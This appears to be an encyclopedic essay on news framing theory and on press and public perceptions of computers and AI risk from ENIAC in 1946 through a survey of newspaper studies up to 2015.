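# How the press framed the risks of autonomous and intelligent machines before 2016

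## What a news frame is and how its influence can be studied

Newspapers and magazines have reported on the dangers of autonomous and "thinking" machines since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. By the end of 2015, their coverage included factory robots, share-trading software, driverless cars, weapons that pick their own targets, and the prospect of a machine more intelligent than any person. Most readers had encountered few of these themselves, so what they knew of the risks came largely from reporters and the people they chose to quote.

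Communication researchers study such coverage by looking at how stories are framed. A *frame* is the choice of what to stress in a story, which suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what people should do about it. Researchers developed the idea by studying political news. The classic studies concern elections, poverty and a Ku Klux Klan rally, so applying their findings to robots means extending them to a different subject.

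### Frame, topic and tone

A short article by an American communication scholar supplied a definition that later studies of AI coverage also use. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as a matter of selection and salience: a writer picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest. In this way the writer can promote

- a definition of the problem (what some agent is doing, and with what costs and benefits);
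- a diagnosis of its cause;
- a moral judgement on the agent and the effects;
- a remedy, with a forecast of what the remedy would achieve.

Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. A civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, "atheistic aggression" was the moral verdict, and American support for the other side was the remedy. Few frames include all four parts. One sentence can serve several of these functions, and many sentences serve none. A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman noted that in the American debate before the Gulf War, the news offered two remedies, war at once or sanctions with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, so hardly anyone argued for it.

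*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) distinguishes an article's topic, which is its manifest subject, from its frame, which is the perspective through which it presents that subject. Tone is separate from both and describes whether a story is favourable, unfavourable or mixed about the technology. If a newspaper runs ten hostile articles about driverless cars, and five blame careless manufacturers while the other five blame absent regulators, the articles share a topic and a tone but use two frames. Entman complained that researchers often miss the frame because they just add up the positive and negative statements in a text, as if each affected the reader equally.

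### Single events and general causes

Stories also differ in how much background they include. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic framing, which presents an issue through a particular case or event, from thematic framing, which presents it through its context and causes. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic framing to a telephoto lens and thematic framing to a wide-angle one. An episodic story about driverless cars covers a single crash, while a thematic one might cover crash rates, testing rules and the manufacturers' finances.

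Iyengar ran experiments to find out whether the difference affects whom people blame. As Springer and Harwood (2023) summarise them, people who saw thematic coverage of crime, poverty and unemployment attributed these problems to societal causes such as failed government programmes, the political climate and the economy. When coverage of poverty focused on particular poor people, viewers were more likely to blame the poor. Iyengar (1996) concluded in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television's steady reliance on episodic coverage obscures the link between national problems and what political leaders do or fail to do. Springer and Harwood see only some support in the experiments for the further prediction that thematic messages make people less willing to cut welfare programmes.

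By analogy, news coverage that presents robot accidents one at a time would lead audiences to blame regulators less. This is a guess, because none of the experiments just described used a story about a machine, and it isn't clear whether "the individual" in a robot accident would be the robot, its operator, or the person it hit.

### What people think about, and how they judge it

News coverage can influence which issues people consider important, which researchers call agenda setting. It can also change how people judge an issue by presenting the same facts differently, which is called a framing effect. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, describe the difference as one between whether we think about an issue and how we think about it.

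*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, by McCombs and Shaw, is the founding study of agenda setting. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked each to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political coverage. The prominence of the main issues in the news correlated with their importance to the voters at +0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

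McCombs and Shaw said that a correlation does not prove agenda setting. They argued, however, that editors were very unlikely to have been copying the concerns of local voters, because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill. They also acknowledged that the coverage reflected the candidates' own emphasis to a considerable degree, so voters and editors may both have taken their priorities from the campaign.

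Agenda setting and framing probably influence readers in different ways. Scheufele and Tewksbury explain agenda setting by accessibility, meaning that an issue comes to mind more easily after it has received a lot of attention. They explain framing by applicability, meaning that a story connects two ideas and the reader then uses one to judge the other. In their example, a report links tax policy to unemployment, so readers judge a tax by its effect on jobs. A report that links factory robots to unemployment would likewise lead readers to judge robots by their effect on jobs, when they might otherwise have judged them by the injuries they cause. This could happen without any change in the number of articles about robots.

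An especially clear example of a framing effect comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts. They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent, but by only 22 percent when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying instead of 200 being saved.

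News stories about the same event rarely differ only in wording. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed people one of two local news reports about the same Klan rally. One treated it as a free speech issue and the other as a disruption of public order, and those who saw the free speech report expressed more tolerance for the Klan. The reports stressed different considerations rather than expressing a single sum in different words. Scheufele and Tewksbury object to calling every such difference framing. They argue that a story about financial risks and a story about social consequences have different contents, and that if this counts as framing, so does most persuasion. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar go further, arguing that the term now covers so many media effects that it explains very little.

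The objection is reasonable for research on effects, but the looser sense is still useful for describing what the press printed, because editors choose what to emphasize far more often than they choose between two equivalent sentences.

### Many machines under one word

The machines in the coverage have little in common technically. A factory robot of the period mostly repeated programmed movements and could injure a worker who stood in the way. A trading program has no body, and its failures appear in market prices. A driverless car has to interpret public streets full of people. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. General AI, a machine able to handle nearly any intellectual task, was still hypothetical in 2015, as was the feared danger that people would be unable to correct or stop it.

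Reporters nonetheless wrote "robot" or "AI" for most of these. One reason is that they had limited space. Scheufele and Tewksbury observe that journalists need frames to fit a complex issue into the space available, and that most use them without intending to deceive anyone. The words are also broad. Nguyen (2023), in *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data*, calls AI an umbrella term and notes that it seems abstract to non-experts, unlike cloning, which a lay reader can picture. "Robot" is easier to picture in a headline because readers have seen robots in films, and Entman lists association with culturally familiar symbols among the ways of making a point salient. An established label is also hard to drop. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a speaker who avoids the accepted term may lose credibility or not make sense to the audience. Campaigners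 and officials who disliked "killer robot" had that difficulty when they used "autonomous weapon" instead.

Using the same word for different machines may lead readers to apply a fear that fits one machine to another. Word choice also complicates research, because a search for "artificial intelligence" misses an article about an "electronic brain" or a runaway trading program.

### An invented accident, told four ways

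In an invented case, a wheeled delivery robot runs into a woman who is kneeling on the pavement to tie her child's shoe, and breaks her wrist. The robot's log shows that its software classed her as a bag of rubbish light enough to push aside. The company had cut its street trials from six months to six weeks because a rival was about to open in the same town. The town has no rule about robots on pavements. Four reporters have all these facts, and each leads with a different one.

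| Invented headline | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Robot attacks mother" | Machines have begun to hurt people | The robot itself | The robot is a menace and the woman its innocent victim | Keep robots away from people, or none given |
| "Robot firm cut safety trials" | An unsafe product is on the street | Managers racing a rival | The company put profit before safety | Fines, compensation, full trials before launch |
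| "No law on pavement robots" | Anyone may run a machine among pedestrians | Lawmakers and councils slower than the technology | Officials neglected their duty | Licences, speed limits, inspection |
| "Robot took woman for rubbish" | Software fails in situations its makers did not foresee | A program that sorts images without knowing what a person is | Weak or absent; perhaps folly in trusting it | Better software, a human supervisor, simpler routes |

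All four stories share a topic and an unfavourable tone, so a researcher who recorded only topic and tone would code them identically. In practice, the stories differ in who has to act afterwards. Under the "attack" headline, neither the firm nor the council has anything in particular to do.

The shortened trials, the missing rule and the software error are compatible explanations, and a careful investigator would probably report all three. But the headline about an attack is false if read literally, because a robot that mistakes a person for rubbish has not attacked anyone. Some frames are therefore less accurate than others, even when every sentence beneath them is accurate. Mentioning the shortened trials in the ninth paragraph would not help much. Entman distinguishes scattered contrary facts from a real challenge to the dominant frame, and most readers remember the frame.

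Three of these versions carry arguments that recur in the press. The shortened trials illustrate the commercial pressure argument, that competition for profit leads firms to release machines with too little safety work. The missing rule illustrates the deployment speed argument, that machines come into use faster than testing, law or public debate can follow. The mistaken bag of rubbish illustrates the missing common sense argument, that machines lack the everyday knowledge of objects and people that lets a person cope with the unforeseen. Similar stories appeared in older coverage of nuclear power. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, two frames dominated reports of the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor: "public accountability", which is close to the story of the careless firm, and "runaway technology", which is close to the attack. *Time* put the reactor on its cover under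 the headline "Nuclear Nightmare".

### What each kind of evidence can show

Entman located frames in four places: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. Most evidence covers only one or two of them.

Researchers can use archives to establish what a newspaper printed, when, in what words, and which experts it quoted. Archives seldom show why an editor chose a headline, and what a researcher finds in them depends on the search term and on which publications a library has digitised.

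Content analysis applies fixed coding rules to many articles and counts the results, which can show whether a topic, tone or frame became more common. It is the best protection against treating a few striking headlines as typical. But people have to write the rules, and the prologue to *Framing public life* warns that labelling an issue and reducing it to a simple theme is less straightforward than it appears in other news research. A count of articles is also not, by itself, evidence of what readers believed. Entman states that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee its influence on the audience, because readers bring their own beliefs.

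By studying a single case, such as one accident, a researcher can compare the coverage with the official investigation and see which known facts reporters left out. A case study cannot show that the case was typical, and researchers tend to study accidents that made headlines. Close reading captures details that coding misses, such as the steps of an argument, its unstated premises, and any conditions attached to a quoted warning. However, two competent readers may disagree, and close reading does not show how often a frame appears. Some researchers therefore combine methods. Nguyen ran an automated analysis of 5,423 articles and selected 400 for close reading.

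Pollsters question the audience directly. McCombs describes the usual measure of the public agenda as some version of Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. An answer of "robots" would show that people were thinking about the issue, but not whether they blamed the machine, the maker or the government. More detailed questions introduce their own frames. Entman cites American survey research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

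Coverage and belief can also move in opposite directions. Powell, in a master's thesis on nuclear fears, notes that the television film *The Day After* and the theory of nuclear winter brought the threat of nuclear war into American homes in the 1980s. Surveys show that the feeling that war was imminent had already peaked in 1982 and was falling. Someone with only the press archive would very likely have inferred that it was rising.

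Experiments give the strongest evidence of cause because participants are randomly assigned to different versions of a story. But the conditions are artificial. A participant reads one report, once, with nobody arguing the other side, and answers questions soon afterwards. Outside the laboratory, frames compete. Scheufele and Tewksbury describe a survey analysis of the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which audiences combined parts of the "war" and "crime" frames instead of adopting either one whole. They also report work by Chong and Druckman in which a weak frame moved some people away from the position it favoured, so a reader who saw "Robot attacks mother" in an actual newspaper might have laughed at it.

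## Early coverage of "electronic brains", 1946 to the 1970s

American newspapers introduced readers to the electronic computer in February 1946, when the US Army unveiled ENIAC. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania had built the machine to calculate firing tables for guns. It weighed 30 tons and contained nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes. *ENIAC 75* (2021) reproduces an Associated Press story that called it a "30-ton monster". Headlines elsewhere called it a "wonder brain", "magic brain" or "mechanical Einstein".

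In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) collected these headlines and argued that they shaped the public's idea of computers for decades. Martin, a computer scientist, had argued more broadly in a 1993 article, "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine", that journalists misled the public with loose metaphors and exaggeration, while the people who built computers tried to correct them. Later research supports her claim about journalists more strongly than her claim about the builders.

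### What the headlines claimed

Martin studied 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She found them among court papers from a lawsuit between two computer companies. Those papers included the personal papers of John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors. She assumed that the clippings were representative and that the headlines were enough for her analysis, so she sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs in the headlines and mostly did not analyze the text of the articles. The machine appeared as a brain, a robot, a human, a calculator or a computer. Its usual qualities were speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness.

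Hardly any of the headlines she reprints concern danger. The *Los Alamos Times* called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein", but meant it as a compliment, since the same sentence praised the machine for avoiding mistakes a person might make. The *New York Post* joked that the machine wouldn't look after the baby yet. *The New York Times* ran a more sober headline, "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". A reader of these papers would probably have come away with an inflated idea of the machine's powers and no particular fear of it.

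Not every reporter seems to have been awestruck. Radio & Television News (1957) recalled that some visitors at the first press showing were excited, others politely interested and a few bored.

### Where the language came from

Scientists objected to the metaphors. When *The Times* of London headed an article "An Electronic Brain" in November 1946, the mathematician Douglas Hartree wrote to complain, and the paper printed his letter under the headline "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term". By June 1949 the paper was running the headline "The Mechanical Brain". Mauchly told a high school student who had written to him about algebra that a calculating machine can do only arithmetic, and that faster machines would make trained mathematicians more necessary.

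Martin counts a passage in the *Baltimore Sun* as another of these corrections. In it, Mauchly takes pains to explain that the machine "does not replace original human thinking". But the *Sun* was repeating a caution from the War Department's (1946) press release announcing ENIAC, which contained almost the same sentence.

Some of the exaggeration came from the release itself. In it the War Department called ENIAC a "mathematical robot", so papers that wrote "robot" had an official precedent. The release did not use the word "brain", which newspapers either thought of themselves or picked up from someone at the demonstration. According to the release, ENIAC's first problem would have taken a trained person 100 years, and the machine needed two weeks, including two hours of computing. Several headline writers used the 100 years and the two hours but left out the two weeks. The most extravagant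 forecast came from the Army, which expected such machines, given the right data, to determine the weather at any spot in an area almost instantly.

Martin is right that headline writers removed qualifications. Her method can't measure how often the articles kept them, but at least two of the newspapers she quotes printed them.

### Scientists without reporters

British radio offers a rough test of her claim about scientists, because the BBC often asked researchers to speak on air in their own words. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, studied the surviving texts of BBC talks from 1946 to 1956. If journalists alone were responsible for the brain comparison, it should be rare in these talks or appear only to be refuted.

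One of the earliest reports compared computers to the brain. In November 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, announced that the National Physical Laboratory would build a computer called ACE. He hoped it would "correspond to a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. A month later Douglas Hartree rejected the phrase "electronic brain" in a broadcast, but he granted that the new machines had "a limited amount of judgement", because they could choose their next step by testing an intermediate result.

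The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter went much further. In February 1948, before he had built anything, he described a mechanical tortoise that would moan in cold weather, prefer women to men and give intruders electric shocks. The tortoises he actually built could steer towards a light and work their way free of obstacles, and the exaggeration was his own rather than a newspaper's.

Alan Turing, who had conceived the ACE, addressed the dispute in May 1951. He said that most scientists probably regarded "mechanical brain" as "a mere newspaper stunt", but he disagreed with them. He thought that existing machines were not brains, but that if a brain is a kind of machine, a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Hartree and others had argued that a computer only carries out what its programmer has thought out in advance. Turing replied that people who give a machine its orders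 do not necessarily know what the consequences will be.

Jones finds that the mathematicians and physicists mostly treated computers as calculators, while speakers with a background in biology were readier to compare them with brains. Two exceptions were Turing, a mathematician who made the comparison, and Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon who was reluctant to. The talks are good evidence of what scientists were willing to tell the public but weaker evidence of what the public heard, since many went out on the Third Programme, which had about 1 percent of the BBC's radio audience in 1949.

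### Analogy, promise and controversy

*Imagining the thinking machine* (Natale and Ballatore, 2017) examines how *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* presented artificial intelligence between 1950 and 1975. Natale and Ballatore collected 1,240 articles from the index of *Scientific American* and about 600 from issues of *New Scientist*, then read about 100 from each magazine closely. Scientists and engineers made up much of the readership, and leading researchers wrote for both magazines. The study describes three patterns in how the magazines built up the "AI myth", its term for the set of beliefs about computers as thinking machines.

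Writers borrowed words from psychology and biology to describe computers, and the words kept their ordinary meanings. In 1971, *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above a report on a robot that gathered information about objects by touching them. The article was unsigned, so it is weak evidence that researchers were responsible for such language. Better evidence is a 1955 *Scientific American* article in which the mathematician John Kemeny wrote that we can conceive of a mechanical counterpart for every human activity.

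Another is the promise that computers would eventually succeed where they had so far failed. In 1964 a *New Scientist* contributor was certain that within twenty years a single computer would be controlling traffic in the busier parts of cities. In 1960 the magazine had suggested that AI might help to find a cure for cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be defined as an error in a control system. Defining the disease this way gives no reason to think a computer could treat it.

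The last pattern is controversy. The press gave sceptics plenty of space from the start. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such attacks helped keep the idea alive, because each one gave its supporters something to answer and the magazines something to print. They compare the field with parapsychology, where believers and debunkers have sustained each other for decades. Hartree's letter to *The Times* would fit this argument, since his objection showed readers the phrase "electronic brain" a second time.

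Controversy produced a lot of writing. In *Thinking machines* (Miller, 1966), the psychologist George Miller complained that dozens of articles and books on minds and machines were appearing daily. But he also thought the output had grown in proportion to the complexity of the machines. If he was right, the argument grew because the machines did, and it need not have sustained the myth. The claim that it did is also hard to test, because if praise and criticism both strengthen the myth, it isn't obvious what kind of article would have weakened it.

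Natale and Ballatore reply that Martin underrates how far researchers believed in the thinking machine and promoted it themselves. Other sources give this claim stronger support. Edmund Berkeley, a computing specialist, called his 1949 book *Giant Brains* and wrote that ENIAC had begun "to earn his own living by electronic thinking". American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, predicting in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Around the same time, the computer scientist Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work by 1985.

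Specialists disagreed about which belief was the myth. A 1977 article in Creative Computing, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, argued that the idea that a computer can do only what someone tells it to do was a damaging myth because it limited people's thinking. Hartree had offered roughly the same idea as reassurance thirty years earlier.

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Martin read newspaper headlines from the months after ENIAC's unveiling, while Natale and Ballatore read specialist magazines from the following decades and selected articles for relevance. Neither study can show which group influenced the other, or how common the idea of the thinking machine was in ordinary newspapers of the 1960s.

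### Jobs, and a computer on television

The fear that did reach print early was that machines would take over people's work. In 1949 the columnist Hal Boyle told readers of the *Evening Independent* that the machine age was making man unnecessary by taking over his functions. Once companies began installing computers in the 1950s, office workers had reason to worry about their own jobs. In Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, the historian Charles Yood describes boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases he found in IBM's archive. In one cartoon, an executive grows tearful over a computer button that does the job he had when he joined the firm.

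Yood thinks the brain metaphor helped people understand computers but also made them anxious, and that it was perhaps the main reason computers were slow to reach their potential in business. The metaphor can't explain all of this, because he also describes methods engineers asking workers to explain the dull parts of their jobs, which would have worried anyone. The industry responded with a public relations campaign that included testimony to Congress.

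A 1961 study by the Bureau of Labor Statistics covered 2,800 employees at 20 companies that had installed a large computer and found that only nine had lost their jobs. Yood adds that some firms moved people to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed, which the layoff figure alone does not show.

Broadcasters sometimes gave computers a personality to calm people. CBS used the UNIVAC computer to forecast the result of the 1952 presidential election, and its news director later wrote that the network had decided to humanise the machine for an audience that might not be ready for it. The presenter treated it as a colleague and called it impolite when it failed to answer him. Early in the evening, UNIVAC forecast a landslide for Eisenhower. The polls had pointed to a close race, so its operators didn't believe the forecast, and CBS viewers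 didn't hear about it for about two hours. The forecast was very nearly correct. Jack Gould, the television critic of *The New York Times*, still judged the computer "more of a nuisance than a help".

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the period's most careful account of how machines might become dangerous. In a BBC talk in April 1951, he said he expected the price of an automatic machine to fall to about the cost of a single labourer. He feared that a few factory owners would "make a quick fortune" while their former employees had no work. Jones knows of no other BBC speaker of the time who recognised that the new computers might raise social issues.

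In 1960 Wiener published a different warning, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", in the journal *Science*. As Hong (2004) explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Wiener argued that machines that learn, such as game-playing programs, can exceed their designers' limitations but still pursue victory exactly as the rules define it. He then imagined people programming such a machine to push the button in a nuclear war. It would probably do anything to secure a nominal victory, even if humanity did not survive. Because it would act quickly and its actions could not be undone, its operators "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

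Wiener's argument is about loss of control, and it doesn't require the machine to be hostile or conscious. It differs from the deployment speed argument because it concerns how fast a single machine acts once it is running. Two of his premises are open to challenge. He assumed that people would hand an irreversible decision to a machine, which they could refuse to do. He also assumed that the machine would learn well enough to outdo its designers outside a board game, though the best-known learning program in 1960 played checkers.

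The best-documented echoes of the warning are in verse and film. In Felicia Lamport's comic poem "A Sigh for Cybernetics" (1961), thinking machines outwit their masters, and scientists fear that the machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners". In the film *Colossus* (1970), a computer develops its own intelligence and enslaves humanity. Hong links this mood to the nuclear arms race and the dispute over automation as well as to Wiener. The machine rebels in both works, whereas Wiener's machine does what people programmed it to do and the fault lies in the goal they gave it. Retelling the story as a revolt makes the machine the cause instead of its programmers, just as "Robot attacks mother" would.

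It is still unclear how much newspapers discussed the 1960 article. Martin's clippings stop in 1947, Jones's broadcasts stop in 1956, and Natale and Ballatore studied two science magazines rather than newspapers.

### What people told pollsters

Martin's claim is about readers, so headlines can't confirm or refute it. The main evidence from the period is a nationwide American survey that Robert Lee conducted in 1963 and published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. Lee found two attitudes, a view of the computer as a tool that benefits people and a view of it as an autonomous thinking entity, impressive and rather unsettling. The two were independent, so whether a person thought computers useful did not predict whether they also thought of them as minds.

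Martin lists some of the statements behind the second attitude. Respondents agreed, for example, that "there is no limit to what these machines can do" and that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening". She points out that the press had been printing these images for nearly twenty years. The president of the computer maker Remington Rand put the number of computers in operation in 1961 at just over 5,000, so most respondents had probably never used one and had little personal experience to weigh against the coverage.

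Still, several other explanations would also fit the match. The same readers had seen films and advertisements about computers, and some had heard scientists make similar claims. Newspapers may also have chosen the brain metaphor because it suited what people already believed about clever machines. Lee's survey recorded opinions only once, seventeen years after the ENIAC headlines, so it can't show whether they changed after the coverage. McCombs and Shaw at least coded the news while they were interviewing voters. One of the survey's statements also contains the phrase "electronic brain machines", so the interviewers were supplying the metaphor whose influence Martin wanted to demonstrate.

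A fairer test would compare people who read a lot of this coverage with similar people who read little. If the press was responsible, heavy readers should have been more likely to see the computer as a thinking entity, but no more likely to see it as useful unless the coverage also promoted that view. The ENIAC headlines did present the computer as useful, so even this comparison would be difficult to interpret.

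The computer itself may have prompted some of these ideas. In *Computer as Rorschach*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle (1980) noted that people were increasingly using computing terms for mental processes in everyday speech. Students talked of "dumping core" when they had to repeat a course's contents in an exam. People borrowed these terms from programmers and did not need journalists to tell them that a computer resembles a mind.

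Martin also cites surveys from 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a significant number of people still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines". Her explanation does not easily account for this, because she says the press's exaggerated images lasted into the early 1960s, and some of the 1991 respondents would have been too young to have read them. Either the early coverage had a very long-lasting effect or something else was renewing the belief. The 1981 Australian survey also found a good deal of concern about lost jobs, dehumanisation and the control that computers might have over people's lives.

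Public opinion of computers in the 1970s was milder than complaints about the coverage might suggest. David Snyder, an analyst at the US tax service, protested in *Computer Abuse* (Snyder, 1976) that computers had received "a lot of bad press", and he thought the public learned about technology mainly through popular media. Yet in the same anthology Ahl (1976) reported a survey in which most people were "remarkably optimistic" about what computers could do for education and other fields. The detailed results, printed as Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), were more mixed. Ninety-two percent of adults agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers. More than a third of respondents thought computers dehumanised society to some extent, and about a quarter thought they took more jobs than they created. The survey's sponsor was a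 magazine for computer enthusiasts, so its respondents may have been friendlier to computers than the general population. Even so, Creative Computing found that many of them were wrong about whether machines or people cause computer mistakes.

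## What counts of newspaper articles show, 1986 to 2015

Martin's collection of ENIAC headlines shows how excited some newspapers were in 1946, but not how typical those papers were. The evidence is better from 1986 on, because researchers can search the digital archives of *The New York Times* and other papers and classify large samples of articles by fixed rules. Their counts suggest that artificial intelligence was a minor subject until about 2009 and that most coverage of it was favourable. The fear of losing control of machines became more common in the years before 2016, but from a very low level.

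There is less evidence for these years than one would expect from the number of studies. Most researchers took up the subject after 2016, when coverage had grown enormously, and many of the articles they coded date from then. The main exception is a study of a single newspaper.

### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, started with the more than 3 million articles that *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all. They chose paragraphs because a single sentence may refer to AI only as "it", and someone reading a whole article may miss the one relevant passage.

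Fast and Horvitz then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, to assess the paragraphs. Three workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism on five-point scales, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. The exercise cost $3,825. The researchers discarded the paragraphs with low relevance ratings, grouped the rest by article and year, and divided the number of AI articles by the newspaper's total output for the year. Without this division, a year in which the newspaper printed more would look like a year of growing interest in AI.

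Coverage fell after 1987, at the start of an "AI winter", a period when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. Coverage was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz were unsure why it rose, but noted that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists at Asilomar, in California. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel that met there, so he was not a neutral judge of its influence.

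Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The division is fairly crude, because any article with an average rating above 3 counted as optimistic, whether it was mildly hopeful or very enthusiastic. The workers who rated the texts also agreed less on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic (70 percent) than on whether it was about AI at all (97 percent).

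The individual hopes and concerns changed more than the overall tone. The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Worry about jobs rose sharply, and the hope that AI would make work easier became less common. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education grew. The complaint that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined. Many of the recent articles that mention it discuss earlier disappointments.

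The archive's subject keywords most strongly associated with AI also changed. In the late 1980s they included "space weapons", when writers speculated that AI might help control President Reagan's missile defence programme. "Chess" appeared in the late 1990s, after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Between 2010 and 2015 the list included "driverless vehicles", "empathy" and "doomsday".

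### How reliable the loss of control figure is

The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years of the newspaper, in fewer than 3 percent of the paragraphs they read. Because there were so few mentions, the result depends heavily on how many workers had to mark a paragraph before it counted.

Fast and Horvitz tested the possible rules on a different concern, military uses of AI. They judged for themselves whether each paragraph marked by at least one worker expressed the concern. Precision is the share of accepted paragraphs that express the concern, and recall is the share of paragraphs expressing the concern that the rule accepts.

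| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Requiring two of the three workers to mark a paragraph removed all the mistakes but also lost 41 percent of the genuine paragraphs. Fast and Horvitz chose to require only one vote because so many of the concerns were rare. They measured perfect recall for this rule, but they checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had marked, so paragraphs that all three missed could not lower the score. They acknowledge that true recall would be lower.

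They did not run this test on loss of control. If the military figures applied to it, about 187 of the 231 mentions would be genuine, and a two-vote rule would have kept about 110. Only a small part of either total can have come from the 1980s, so a few misreadings from that decade could change "more than triple" to "double" or "quadruple".

Random mistakes probably did not create the rise. If the true share of articles rose from 1 percent to 4 percent, and false marks added one percentage point in both periods, the measured share would rise from 2 percent to 5 percent. It would grow by a factor of 2.5 rather than 4. A bias that changed over time would be a bigger problem. The workers read the articles in about 2016, when warnings about AI were well known, and they may have recognised the fear more easily in recent wording.

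Some of the mentions of loss of control may also come from film reviews. Fast and Horvitz's examples for this category were Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina*. They also found that references to AI in fiction had increased, and the published figures for loss of control do not separate film reviews from news reports that quote scientists.

To find out whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, they also examined Reddit, a large online discussion site. They used the labelled paragraphs to train a simple program to recognise loss of control from the words in a text, then ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a sample of 100 posts checked by hand, 80% of those the program flagged were about loss of control. The share of posts about loss of control changed over time in much the same way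 as the share of newspaper articles.

This is decent evidence that worries after 2010 were not limited to the newspaper, but it can't confirm the comparison with the 1980s. It also doesn't show who influenced whom, because Reddit users often discuss news stories and some of the posts may have been reactions to the same articles.

For the years before 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only the newspaper's short summaries of its articles. They found 247 summaries between 1956 and 1986 that mentioned robots and 40 that mentioned AI, the first of these from 1977. They considered this too few to show a trend and noted the themes instead. The robots of the 1950s were mostly missiles, including one "almost human robot of the skies", and those of the 1960s and 1970s were mostly in space. The first worry about AI taking jobs and the first report of a robot killing a worker both date from the early 1980s.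 The summaries suggest that readers in the 1960s mostly saw "robot" used for space hardware, so the decade's films about rebellious computers seem less typical of what the newspaper printed.

### Other studies, and how much of them predates 2016

Several other research teams have coded AI news. *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) covers two American newspapers from 1985 to 2020. *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021) covers three decades of Austrian news. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) uses software to sort articles from two newspapers and two technology sites. *AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) looks only at articles about the ethics of AI. Chuan and colleagues, who distinguished topic from frame, coded five American newspapers.

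| Study | Outlets | Years | Articles coded | Evidence from before 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | *The New York Times* | 1986–2016 | All that mention AI | All but the last few months |
| Cools and colleagues | *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* | 1985–2020 | 1,039 | 31 of 36 years, but no yearly counts of frames |
| Brantner and Saurwein | Austrian newspapers, magazines and broadcasts | 1991–2018 | 1,176 | Just over a quarter of the articles on AI; more on robots |
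| Chuan and colleagues | Five American newspapers | 2009–2018 | 399 | About 67 articles |
| Nguyen and Hekman | *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired*, *Gizmodo* | 2010–2021 | 3,098 | Six years, before coverage peaked |
| Ouchchy and colleagues | English-language news on AI ethics | 2013–2018 | 254 | Fewer than 125 articles, none from 2013 |

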